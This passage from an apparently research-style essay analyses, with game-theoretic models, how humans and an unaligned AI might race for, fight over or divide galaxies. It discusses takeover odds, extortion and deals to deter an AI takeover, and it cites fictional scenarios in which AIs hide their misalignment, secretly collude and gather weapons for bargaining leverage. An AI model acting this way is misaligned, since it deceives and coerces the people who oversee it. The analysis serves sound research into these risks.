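| 10% | 32% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.19 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.02 |

Humans with a hundredth of the first galaxy could win a tenth of the second and make the AI lose almost twice that, since it would both give up territory and use up resources to keep the rest. In *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith describe a general pattern in which poorer sides often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. But when conflict is decisive enough, the richer side pulls further ahead.

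The race in Sandberg's *Space races* is an extreme case of a decisive conflict, because the side with more resources can see where its rival's probes are going and reach every target first. If humans own 10% of the first galaxy, the AI can take the whole of the second by spending slightly more than 0.1. The AI then loses at most about 0.1 if the humans carry out their threat, instead of 0.53, and the humans would gain nothing by doing so.

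Facing more than one opponent can also keep a side from competing. In a Tullock contest between two players, both always spend something, but Díaz-García and colleagues show that with three players, one may spend nothing. A player drops out if its relative cost, meaning its cost divided by the value it places on the prize, is at least the sum of the other two players' relative costs. Humans who value the second galaxy at 0.2 have a relative cost of 5. If they faced two separate AIs that each valued it at 1, the AIs' relative costs would sum to only 2, so humans would spend nothing.

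Humans could use the same effect if they had several aligned AIs competing on their behalf. In the main model of Díaz-García and colleagues, a coordinator cannot control what its subordinates spend but can decide how to divide the winnings among them. It does best by giving the less efficient subordinate a more generous rate, so that both compete hard. In one example, where the subordinates' unit costs are 10 and 3 and the opponent's is 9, this raises the share of the prize won by the coordinator's side from 82% to 91%. But the coordinator in the model doesn't count what its subordinates spend, so this approach wins more territory without necessarily reducing waste.

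### The bargaining range

If a race makes both sides poorer, they should both prefer some deal to racing. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the same point to explain why wars happen. War destroys lives and resources whoever wins, so there should be a division that both sides would have preferred to fighting. Any good explanation of a war between rational opponents has to show why they failed to agree on one.

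Goldstein applies this bargaining model to AI and humanity. Suppose that an unaligned AI has an 80% chance of winning a war over the second galaxy, and that the war would destroy 10% of the galaxy. From fighting, the AI can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the galaxy and humans 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. Both sides would therefore do better with any deal that gives the AI between 72% and 82%. This range is 10 percentage points wide because the war would destroy 10% of the galaxy.

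The range is much wider in the race where humans value the second galaxy at 0.2. The AI gains 0.69 by racing, so it would give up as much as 31% of the galaxy to avoid a race. Humans gain only 0.006, which is worth about 3% of the galaxy to them. Both sides would therefore prefer any deal that gave humans between 3% and 31% to a race. The range is about 28% wide, and this width again comes from what the race would use up. The AI would spend 0.139, and humans would spend 0.028, which is worth another 0.139 of the galaxy to them. An even split is outside the range, since the AI would rather race than give up half.

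Fearon's result requires that both sides be risk-neutral or risk-averse and that what they are fighting over be divisible. Space is highly divisible, since it contains billions of galaxies. Fearon also notes that rivals can handle an indivisible prize by taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts.

A deal may not prevent all the waste, because each side wants to be strong when it negotiates. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that if two sides divide a prize according to their chances of winning a war, they arm just as heavily as if they expected to fight. They arm less if they agree to split equally whatever they save by avoiding war. If a war would destroy 40% of the second galaxy, for example, each side would spend 0.15 on arms under that rule instead of 0.25, and would end up with 0.85. That is better than a race but less than the 1 each could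 have had if they trusted each other.

### Why they might fight anyway

Disagreement about who would win can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, but humans think they have a 50% chance. If both expect a war to destroy 10% of the galaxy, the AI will insist on at least 72% of it and humans on at least 45%. These add up to 117%, so no deal can satisfy both.

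Fearon argues that rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they could in principle resolve any disagreement by sharing what they know. But each wants to look strong to get better terms, which gives the other a reason to doubt what it hears. Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between humans and AI because they have never fought a war, benchmark scores reveal little about military strength, and many people may not take an AI seriously as an opponent. Humans would also find it especially hard to prove their strength in a race for the stars. If their best hope was to concentrate on a few secret targets, revealing their plans would let the AI commit more resources to those targets than they did.

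Shifting power can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on their chances of winning and on how destructive a war would be. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of winning a war today but would have only a 10% chance later, that any war would destroy 10% of the resources, and that 90% of the value lies in the later period. If humans fight now, they can expect 45% of the total value. If they wait, the AI could demand at least 81% of the later value, leaving humans at most 19% of it. Even if the AI gave them everything available today, they would get at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19, or about 27% of the total. Humans would therefore do better to fight now, although both sides would prefer a deal that the AI could be trusted to keep.

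The example fits space well because almost all the value of the reachable universe lies in the future. Goldstein adds that a bargain can shift the balance of power. Israel and its neighbours could not easily compromise over the Golan Heights because whoever held the high ground would have the advantage in the next war. Stars present the same problem because a side that receives them can use them to build ships and weapons.

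Patience can also make war more attractive. In a two-period model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, a war today eliminates the loser, so the winner never has to arm again. After a peace deal, both sides must arm again in the next period. If they value the two periods equally and m = 1, both prefer war whenever it would destroy less than 20% of the resources. With a longer future, they would prefer war even if it destroyed more. A patient AI has the most to lose from a threat to its expansion, and it would also gain the most from permanently removing its rival. The result depends on the two sides being unable to make a lasting agreement to limit their weapons.

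Each side would be tempted to break such an agreement. If both sides in the two-galaxy game promise to spend only 0.01 and split the second galaxy, each ends up with 0.99. If one secretly spends 0.09 instead, it wins 90% of the second galaxy and ends up with 1.31, while the side that kept its promise gets 0.59. The victim could respond if it noticed, but by then the other side's probes might be beyond reach.

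Two sides may fail to limit a conflict even if both want to. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. Human armies have often relied on obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, to become that confident. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would share fewer of them.

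### Sides that would not mind the waste

An AI with locust values doesn't care how much of the first galaxy it burns, so in the two-galaxy game it would spend its entire half. The humans' best response would be to spend 0.21, which would win them 29% of the second galaxy and leave them with 0.59 in total, instead of the 0.75 they would have against an ordinary opponent. The AI would still lose that 29% because of the race, but only the humans would lose from the waste itself.

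A side that is satisfied with a small share would lose little utility from the waste. For example, an AI might have the utility function x/(x + 0.01), where x is now its share of the two galaxies. Racing reduces its share from 50% to 37.5%, which lowers its utility by less than 1%. Without a deal, this AI would still race, because more is always slightly better for it, but threatening it with a race would have little effect.

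Dai raises a stranger possibility, in which value rises faster than resources. Computation produces entropy that must be disposed of, and the amount a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass. The matter of two galaxies in one black hole might therefore be more than twice as valuable as the matter of one.

Suppose each side values an outcome at the square of the resources it controls. If the two sides divide the two galaxies evenly, each has one, with a value of 1. If they fight a war that destroys a quarter of everything, the winner has 1.5 galaxies, worth 2.25. An even chance of winning is then worth about 1.13, so both sides prefer the war to the even split. They would still prefer war as long as it destroyed less than about 29% of the total.

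Fearon's assumption about risk fails here, since each side would rather gamble on everything than accept half. But the sides could gamble without going to war. Drawing lots for both galaxies would give each side an even chance of a prize worth 4, or 2 on average. They could also pool their matter in a single black hole and share its use. Either arrangement would be much better than war, if the sides could trust each other to honour it. A side that lost the draw but still had ships and weapons might not hand over its galaxy.

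### Is space constant-sum?

Ryan Greenblatt thinks the long-run contest is mostly constant-sum, at least once people have almost completely solved alignment and for those who care mainly about the far future. They want long-run resources, and the total is nearly fixed. He allows for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. He also expects negotiation over space to be fairly easy.

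Dai replies that however easy the negotiation, some parties can credibly threaten to burn resources and others cannot. This gives the first group an advantage even if nobody burns anything. Dai illustrates this with a separate game about a dangerous button. The mere possibility of a destructive war has the same effect. Another participant in the discussion thinks Dai's criticism is too broad, since by their count only two of Christiano's eleven ways for strategy-stealing to fail involve situations that aren't constant-sum. They find it more useful to ask how far a particular situation is from constant-sum, and why.

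Greenblatt and Dai are partly answering different questions. Greenblatt may well be right that little would be wasted, and Ord's estimates of what a race could consume give him some support. But Taylor's theorem holds only if the total is the same in every possible outcome, including those that everyone avoids, because those outcomes determine what each side can demand. In the race where humans value the second galaxy at 0.2, the two sides own equal resources and might well reach a deal that wastes nothing. Humans would still get only 3% to 31% of the second galaxy, whereas a constant-sum game would have guaranteed them half.

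If Greenblatt is right about the physics, however, humans would be in a stronger position. Suppose again that neither side can usefully spend more than 0.01, and that humans still value the second galaxy at 0.2. Both sides would spend the full 0.01 and split the galaxy evenly. Humans would gain 0.09, about 16 times as much as in the wasteful race, and the AI would gain 0.49 instead of 0.69. The AI would have to offer humans at least 45% of the galaxy to avoid the race. A race that wastes little is therefore a more credible threat than a wasteful one, and here it also leaves the AI worse off, provided the AI cannot get there first.

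## Arguments about attacking or destroying settled resources

If an unaligned AI reaches a star first, humans with aligned AI could still threaten what it has settled. They could attack its star systems one at a time, or threaten to ruin a whole region of space, including any part they hold themselves. The evidence on attacks comes from calculations about weapons nobody has built. Physicists don't yet know whether the largest dangers are possible.

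### Attack and defence across interstellar distances

An attack is a serious threat only if it might succeed. Success would be unlikely under defence dominance, where holding a star system takes far fewer resources than capturing it. In a 2026 video for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin discusses the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between neighbouring galaxies, in which each side controls all the energy of its own galaxy and has nothing left to invent. Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage.

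Lasers give no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. Collectors around many stars might together deliver 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond. But an attacker in Andromeda sees its targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a space habitat changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those five million years, it would end up about 1,000 times the Earth-Sun distance from where the attacker expected it. Stars and planets can't dodge, so a careful defender would move its industry into billions of habitats that change course at random.

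Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they travel slower than light, so the defender can see them coming. A projectile that covers a distance L at speed v gives at most L/v − L/c of warning.

| Speed | Energy per kilogram, in TNT | Warning from the nearest star | From across the Milky Way | From Andromeda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of light speed | 28 megatons | 170 days | 11,000 years | 280,000 years |
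| 99% | 130 megatons | 15 days | 1,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 99.9% | 460 megatons | 37 hours | 100 years | 2,500 years |

If the defender doesn't notice the launch, it has less time to respond. But it doesn't need to destroy the projectile, since a small sideways push will make it miss.

An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that pushing a projectile off course would take a lot of energy. In its example, a million-tonne projectile is one light-hour away and approaching at 90% of light speed. To make it miss by 100 kilometres, the defender has to push it sideways at 25 metres per second, which the critique estimates would take about 10²⁰ joules. But the attacker must have used at least 10²⁶ joules to launch it, so the defender still uses less than a millionth as much energy. It would be a bigger problem for the defender if the attacker broke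 the projectile into millions of pieces and added decoys, because the defender would have to track them all.

The critique also objects that laser beams spread. An infrared beam sent from Andromeda by a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would light up a spot nearly 30 million kilometres in radius. The critique says that narrowing the spot to a few hundred kilometres would take an array at least 10¹⁴ metres across, but its own formula gives about 10¹¹ metres, less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A civilisation with a whole galaxy's resources could presumably build an array that size.

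Invasion ships seem a worse way to attack than either weapon. They have to brake, which makes them easy to see, and they must fight far from home against a defender with all its industry nearby.

According to the critique, defence probably does dominate, but the argument for this is circular because it assumes two equal sides. This is the critique's most important objection for a conflict between humans and AI. An AI that had only just reached a galaxy would have a few young colonies and few defences, so humans would have a much better chance of dislodging it early. Shorter distances also help the attacker. Within the Solar System, a defender would have less than seven minutes' warning of a projectile launched from one light-hour away at 90% of light speed.

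Humans would also be very vulnerable if most of them still lived on Earth, because its orbit is predictable. In an exchange of threats, an unaligned AI spread over many moving habitats could hit Earth far more easily than humans could hit the AI. Neither side could count on its defences against hacking. If the unaligned AI subverted the aligned AI in charge of a star system, it could take the system without a physical attack.

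If defence dominates, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Wiblin says that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would end up with fewer of them if it invaded its neighbours. Humans would therefore gain little by threatening to take galaxies back later, and would have to make any threat to contest them before the AI was well established.

Threatening to punish the AI later has problems too. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that punishment across millions of light years is bound to fail, because neighbours would take so long to learn of an offence and respond. The delay alone would do little to weaken the threat to a patient AI, because a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, and losing it five million years from now is almost as bad as losing it today. But the AI could spend those five million years building defences, and by then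 humans might have no reason to carry out the punishment.

### Would a settled galaxy be at war?

Fear can start even an unprofitable war. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concludes that settling the universe could make human extinction more likely. The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the argument, starting from Hobbes's view that people without a government will fight for resources, safety and reputation. Torres argues that nobody could govern a settled galaxy. Its colonies would evolve into different species that struggled to understand one another, and messages between them would take too long. Some colonies might also have weapons so powerful that deterrence would be unreliable. Nobody could therefore rule out a catastrophic war.

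*Thomas Hobbes in Space* replies that war is not necessarily likely just because it is possible. Colonies 200 light years apart that share no resources and seldom communicate would have less to fight about than people crowded together on Earth.

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a longer reply to Torres, rejects the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns converted to energy. It would also take tens of millions of years, and the victims' industry might survive on the scattered stars. The reply adds that aggression is a product of natural selection, which minds that were no longer biological would leave behind.

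These replies are less reassuring about an unaligned AI. Distant colonies have little to fight over only if they are content with what they have, and an AI that wants as many stars as possible would not be. An AI also doesn't need biological emotions to attack for fear of losing power. Fearon's work on shifting power shows that a calm, rational side may attack now because it expects to be weaker later.

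The energy requirement is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because 3,000 suns are only about one in 80 million of the Milky Way's stars. A civilisation that could freely turn matter into energy could supply that much. Delivering the energy to every star would be much harder, and would achieve little if the AI's factories survived.

There are no known interstellar wars that could settle the argument. Nautilus reports that some people suggest we see no aliens because aggressive species have attacked one another and the rest are hiding, while others think such wars are very unlikely.

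### Scorched earth

Torres's critics are more convincing when they argue that plunder would not be worthwhile. *Space races* describes a scorched-earth tactic in which a settler that can turn matter into energy burns its system rather than surrender it, so the invader uses up its own resources and gains nothing.

Suppose a star system is worth V to an invader, who has a probability p of winning and must spend k on the attack. If the defender burns a fraction b of the system when it loses, the invader can expect

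p × (1 − b) × V − k

With V = 100, p = 0.9 and k = 20, the invader gains 70 if the defender burns nothing and loses 15.5 if the defender burns 95% of the system. The invasion stops being worthwhile once the defender can burn about 78%.

Threats to destroy valuable resources are usually hard to believe, but they are credible from a defender about to lose everything, because it gives up nothing by destroying them. The threat is weaker if the invader offers good terms for surrender, or if the defender would rather someone use the resources than nobody.

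The defender also has to use up the system's resources quickly. If it could use only starlight, it would use up only about one part in 50 million of a star like the Sun, even with 280,000 years' warning. It might still wreck the planets and factories, as *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* expects desperate defenders to do. The paper adds that an invader who wanted the stars themselves could find billions of undefended ones elsewhere.

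Scorched-earth tactics would protect an AI's holdings as well as human ones. Humans could not profit by seizing the AI's stars, however many aligned AIs they had, and even a much stronger AI could not profit by seizing a few distant systems from humans. An agreement to divide space would be easier to trust because neither side would have much reason to break it later. These tactics would do little for Earth, since burning it would kill the people the threat was supposed to protect.

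Burning a system rather than surrendering it fails as a tactic against an invader who wants something other than resources, as *Space races* acknowledges. If humans attacked an AI's system to deprive the AI of it, burning the system would achieve their goal. Suppose the AI values the system at 100, and humans can spend 20 for a 50% chance of winning it. If the AI burns the system whenever it loses, its expected loss is 50, while humans lose the 20 they spent. Humans might therefore have an effective threat, though carrying it out would leave them worse off. They would also have to overcome the AI's ordinary defences, so their chance of winning might be far below 50%.

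The same exception applies to the AI. If it wanted to eliminate humans because it feared them as future rivals, their ability to burn their own stars would not deter it.

### Dangers to a whole region

Forethought points out that even if every star could defend itself, one reckless or murderous civilisation might still be able to destroy everything around it. Jordan Stone's post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists ways this might happen. Stone worries most about four of them:

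- vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space
- ideas so harmful and contagious that they could bring down civilisations
- self-replicating spacecraft built to destroy any civilisation they find
- travel faster than light, if physics allows it, which could make an attack impossible to see coming

Stone calls these dangers highly theoretical. His estimate of the chance that they are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from 20% to 70%, depending on the day.

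Lukas, a commenter on the post, was less worried about most of the list. He thought an advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy hostile self-replicating machines before they became too strong. He put the chance that attackers have the advantage in space at under 50%, though he said he wasn't very confident. He was especially concerned about vacuum decay, which he saw as one way attackers might gain the advantage.

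Physicists describe space as filled with fields, including the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the field to a boulder resting in a valley. If there is a deeper valley, the field's present state is only metastable, and quantum physics allows the field to reach the deeper valley without climbing the hill in between. The change would spread at close to the speed of light and alter the laws of physics wherever it went. Physicists aren't completely sure what would happen then, but probably nothing now in the universe would survive.

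Whether the deeper valley exists depends largely on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is completely stable only if this mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV, a unit of particle mass. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured value as 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV. The two figures are about one standard deviation apart, so the vacuum could still be stable. If it is metastable and left alone, it should last far longer than the present age of the universe. This all assumes that current theory holds at energies far beyond any experiment, and undiscovered particles could change the answer.

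Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists how likely it is that the vacuum is metastable, and 20 replied. Their average answer was 45.6%, but seven said 10% or less, seven said 70% or more, and six said 50%, often to indicate that they had no idea.

The survey also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause vacuum decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 respondents said there was no chance, while five put it at 90% or higher. The published average is 18.8%, but the individual answers described in the paper imply an average of at least 25%. Both averages obscure how divided the respondents were. Stone and colleagues don't claim that their respondents represent physicists in general. They also suspect that some gave low answers for fear of alarming the public about present-day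 experiments, which the survey does not suggest are dangerous.

Some of the high answers relied on the idea that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone found this persuasive. Lukas replied that physicists can say how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

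Even vacuum decay could not reach everything. A commenter on Stone's post noted that the expansion of space will eventually cut groups of galaxies off from one another. A catastrophe spreading at light speed could reach only as far as a probe travelling at light speed. By Ord's figures, a catastrophe that began in the Milky Way ten billion years from now could therefore reach only about 20% of the galaxies within reach today.

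Humans would find it hard to use such a danger as a threat. An AI that knew more physics than they did might know the threat was empty. If it knew the danger was real, it could probably make the same threat itself.

The danger could also make a peaceful division of space harder. Suppose a region contains 100 billion self-governing star systems, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of destroying the whole region. The region has about a 10% chance of being destroyed each century, and a 99% chance within 5,000 years. An AI that believed this might refuse to leave humans even one star unless someone could police that star, and humans would have the same reason to worry about the AI.

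### The button game

Wei Dai's button game shows how a risk of total destruction can help one side even if neither side takes it. Player A gets 3 for winning, 2 if player B wins, and 0 if both lose. Player B gets 3 for winning and 0 otherwise.

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses, A has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. A can work out what to do by starting with B's decision:

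1. B would expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing and nothing from surrendering, so B would press.
2. If A passes, A can therefore expect only a 60% chance of B winning, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A.
3. If A presses, A can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
4. If A surrenders, B wins for certain, which is worth 2 to A.

A would rather see B win than risk losing it all, while B doesn't care whether A wins. So A surrenders, and B gets everything without anyone pressing the button. Christiano's minority with little to lose has a similar advantage.

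Changing how much each player values the other's victory, with A still moving first, changes the result:

| A's value if B wins | B's value if A wins | What happens | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | A surrenders | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | Both pass | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2 | A presses | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | A presses | 1.8 | 0 |

Two players who each see a lot of value in the other's victory do not press the button, and they do best overall. If neither sees any value in the other's victory, there is a 40% chance that everything is lost. If one sees none and the other sees a lot, the one who sees none does better.

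An unaligned AI might well gain nothing from human success. If it wants only paperclips, a galaxy full of happy people is no better to it than an empty one. It is harder to say whether humans would gain anything from the AI's success. Some might value an AI civilisation if it contained conscious beings whose lives went well. Others would see no value in it, or might expect so much suffering that they preferred an empty universe. Such people would be much harder to coerce and much more dangerous to provoke.

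In Dai's game, A surrenders only if B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to A, which is 60% of the value of A's own victory. Few people would rate a universe run by an unaligned AI that highly if it also meant the end of humanity. But if the AI promised to leave the Solar System alone, people who cared little about the rest of space might think that outcome nearly as good as winning, and would then surrender rather than risk the Earth.

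Humans who care less than the AI about distant galaxies seem to have an advantage in threatening to ruin one if the damage stays there. But if the damage would also reach Earth, as vacuum decay eventually would, those humans may have more to lose than the AI.

### Destroying what one also values

Humans who carried out a threat to ruin a region would lose whatever they owned there and any value they saw in the AI's share. Suppose humans hold 10% of the reachable universe and the AI holds 90%, and humans think resources are worth a tenth as much in the AI's hands as in their own. If human ownership of everything is worth 100 points to them, ruining everything would lose them 10 points from their own share and 9 from the AI's.

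Suppose they demand another 4.5% of the universe from the AI. The transfer would be worth only 4.05 points to them, because they already place some value on the AI having those resources. If the AI refused, they would have to give up 19 points. The threat is therefore worthwhile only if they think the AI is more than 82% likely to give in, and the AI might reasonably doubt that they would sacrifice so much over such a small demand.

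One answer is that humans need only threaten to create a risk. Dai makes this point about conflict in general, and the button in his game works this way. If humans threatened a 5% chance of ruining everything, the AI would expect to lose 4.5% of the universe by refusing, so it would have reason to accept any smaller demand. Humans would expect to lose only 0.95 points by carrying out the threat. To justify demanding almost the same amount as before, they would need to think there was at least about a 19% chance that the AI would give in.

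Threatening a smaller risk is therefore more believable, but the danger builds up if neither side backs down. After ten confrontations that each carried a 5% risk, there would be a 40% chance that everything had been destroyed. Humans would also need a way to create a 5% risk without accidentally creating a much larger one, which would be especially hard if nobody fully understood the physics involved. The AI could use the same tactic against them.

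There is also a moral objection to destroying resources that others could have used. Vacuum decay would kill everyone it reached, including humans who had opposed the threat and any aliens who knew nothing of the dispute. Ruining even an uninhabited galaxy would take it from anyone who might have lived there later. If the AI's civilisation contained conscious beings, an attack might also harm many who had no part in its decisions.

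A threat that works destroys nothing, but to work it would have to make the unaligned AI believe that humans might carry it out. Humans could do this by, for example, handing the decision to a machine that they could not overrule. A false alarm could then lead the machine to destroy resources even if the unaligned AI had done nothing wrong. An aligned AI might also refuse to serve as that machine, and if the unaligned AI expected it to refuse, the threat would do little to deter it.

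## Scenarios and proposals for dividing space by agreement

An AI has reason to give in to a threat only if it expects to do better by holding back than by defying the humans. For an AI that wants to expand, the obvious offer is a share of space. A few writers have described such a bargain in detail, mostly in fiction. Their scenarios can illustrate a deal and expose missing steps, but they can't test whether anyone would make or keep it, because the writer decides what everyone does.

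### Two stories about AIs dividing space

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which has two endings. In the more hopeful one, the United States has an aligned superintelligence called Safer-4 by mid-2028. China has DeepCent-2, which hides that it is unaligned. DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it cares nothing for China. It wants to accumulate computing power and work on interesting research problems forever, settling the stars for resources.

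The two AIs divide property rights in space according to their relative power, so Safer-4 gets most of them. DeepCent-2 has so little interest in Earth that it will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few extra percent of space. DeepCent-2 is the weaker side and could expect to lose a fight over space, though nobody explicitly threatens to keep it out.

Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third one, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce their treaty. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips with these under a public peace agreement, which hides the AIs' real deal from China. Once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, anyone who wants to break the treaty has to win a civil war first, so the AIs don't need to find every old chip.

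*AI 2027* is meant as a forecast, not a recommendation, and its writers think this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. A summary on the AI 2027 website describes the deal as resources in deep space in return for cooperation now. DeepCent-2 therefore has to cooperate first and receive the resources later.

The unaligned side does much better in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), written with help from the same team. Two unaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, gather conventional and biological weapons but give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They threaten to try anyway unless the aligned AI, Elara-3, shares the universe with them. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and humans keep 25%.

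Both sides could prefer this bargain to war, even though it looks terrible for the stronger side. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 want as much space as possible and would get nothing after a failed takeover, they should accept any joint share above 10%. Suppose that humans would get everything if the takeover failed, and that they would be half satisfied with 1% of the reachable universe. By the formula used earlier for a satiable AI, they would accept as little as 8% to avoid the risk, even ignoring the people a war would kill. Any deal that gave the two AIs between 10% and 92% would then be better than war for everyone. In the story, the two AIs get 75% because they know that Elara-3 is risk-averse and hates the thought of war.

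Humans might have done better if they had already been able to contest space. If aligned probes had been on their way to claim half the galaxies, and nobody on Earth could have recalled them, a successful takeover would have been worth only half as much. Agent-4 and Deep-2 should then have been willing to settle for 5%.

The story's treaty also takes time to enforce. The AIs need nearly a year to manufacture enough chips for Consensus-1. For the first few months, people shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and search for hidden data centres and weapons. They then fit servers with devices that let inspectors confirm nobody is training AI on them, and gradually bring the data centres back online. Even once Consensus-1 runs on most chips, the AIs aren't entirely confident that it will honour their secret deal, because they find alignment difficult too.

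The author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Two earlier drafts with different endings ran into problems, and the author went back to the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. The resemblance between the stories is therefore not much evidence that real AIs would choose the same solution.

### A plan for dividing space among humans

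The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, describes what its writers think should happen. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown" and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved its ideas about space to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that the idea of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

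Expansion comes late in the plan. AIs about as capable as the best human experts first spend roughly a decade on alignment and other problems. Around 2040, people are very confident that the AIs are aligned and give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes next, and the AIs and human governments decide what to do with the stars only after that. Alexander would accept a delay until 2100 if the AIs needed that long to be sure that superintelligence was safe. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, the extra 60 years would mean losing about 180 galaxies out of 20 billion.

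*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) describes and criticises how the plan would allocate rights. Many people would receive claims to resources in space, which they could sell, perhaps after a waiting period. One version reserves 10% for people who behaved altruistically. Another releases 10% of the resources immediately, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on.

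Dividing space equally among eight billion people would give each person about two and a half galaxies. The critique predicts that the rich would buy most of these, just as a few people gained control of Russian industry after ordinary citizens sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply. It proposes either banning sales or allocating only the space within 1,000 light years now and deciding on each more distant shell later. At the density Sandberg uses for nearby stars, the first shell would contain at most 17 million solar systems, so almost all of space would remain unallocated.

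If space is released gradually, with delays that keep growing tenfold, the last tenth would be released after 10 billion years. By then, only about 20% of the galaxies reachable today would still be within reach of the Milky Way. The rest would be lost unless someone settled them before anyone owned them.

However, keeping some galaxies in reserve could be useful for a deal with an unaligned AI. Alexander says humans should be prepared to trade with any AI that escapes or comes close to escaping. If every galaxy already had a human owner, humans would have to take some back to give to the AI, and the AI might reasonably doubt that the owners would agree. Releasing the AI's share gradually would also give it a reason to keep its side of the deal.

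Dividing space too early could also cause trouble. *Carving up the future* compares it to the treaty in which Spain and Portugal split the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return, with no maps and no agreement that he had found a new continent. The post suggests starting now with the outcomes everyone wants to rule out, since people may agree on those even if they can't agree on what to build. The treaty also didn't stop England and France, which had not signed it, from colonising North America, and an AI might likewise disregard a deal over space made before it was built.

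The supplement warns, as the critique acknowledges, that if people expect bargaining power to determine who gets what, they will spend the transition to superintelligence competing for it instead of reducing risks. The same applies to AIs. In the scenario with Elara-3, Agent-4 gathers weapons partly because they will improve its position in a deal if it can't take over. Humans who gave every AI a share in proportion to the harm it could do would encourage more of this. They could avoid some of it by making a fixed offer before the AI had anything to threaten them with.

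### How large an offer would have to be

Giving an AI a small share of the reachable universe could be a minor loss for humans and still an enormous gain for the AI. One percent is 200 million galaxies. If humans had divided space equally among themselves, each person would give up a fortieth of a galaxy and keep nearly two and a half. People who mainly care about what happens on Earth, or in their own lifetimes, would hardly notice the loss.

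Suppose an AI wants as many galaxies as possible, has a probability p of taking over if it tries, and gets nothing if it fails. Humans offer it a share x for cooperating, and it thinks they will pay with probability q. It should accept if

x > p / q

An AI that has a 0.5% chance of taking over, and thinks humans are 50% likely to keep their word, would therefore accept any share of the universe above 1%. People who cared only about how many galaxies they kept would refuse to offer that much, since they would be giving up 1% of the universe to avoid a 0.5% risk of losing all of it. People who also expected to die in a takeover would probably offer it.

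A threat lowers the price. If humans could be expected to destroy or win back a fraction d of whatever the AI gained by taking over, it should accept any x above p(1 − d)/q. For an AI with a 20% chance of success, the smallest acceptable share is:

| | AI thinks payment is 50% likely | AI thinks payment is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 40% | 22% |
| Threat to a quarter of its winnings | 30% | 17% |

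In this example, humans keep a larger share by being trustworthy than by being threatening. The two can also conflict, as in Pauly's assurance dilemma. If the threat made the AI suspicious, so that it put the chance of receiving its share at 60% instead of 90%, it would demand a 25% share, and humans would have done better not to threaten it.

Even if a very capable AI trusted humans completely, it would demand a large share of the universe in exchange for not trying to take over. With an 80% chance of taking over and no threat against it, it would want 80%. *Making deals with early schemers* also predicts large demands from such an AI. Humans would get the best terms from an AI that was still weak but could already offer something useful, such as honest work on alignment or a warning about other AIs.

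### Why either side might not expect to be paid

An AI today can't own property, sign a contract or sue anyone who breaks one, so if humans promised it a galaxy, it would have no legal way to collect. One remedy would be to give AIs the basic economic rights that corporations already have. If humans and AIs can't rely on each other's promises, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other, regardless of what the other side does. Trade would give both sides a reason to keep the relationship going, since an AI that destroyed its customers would lose their business.

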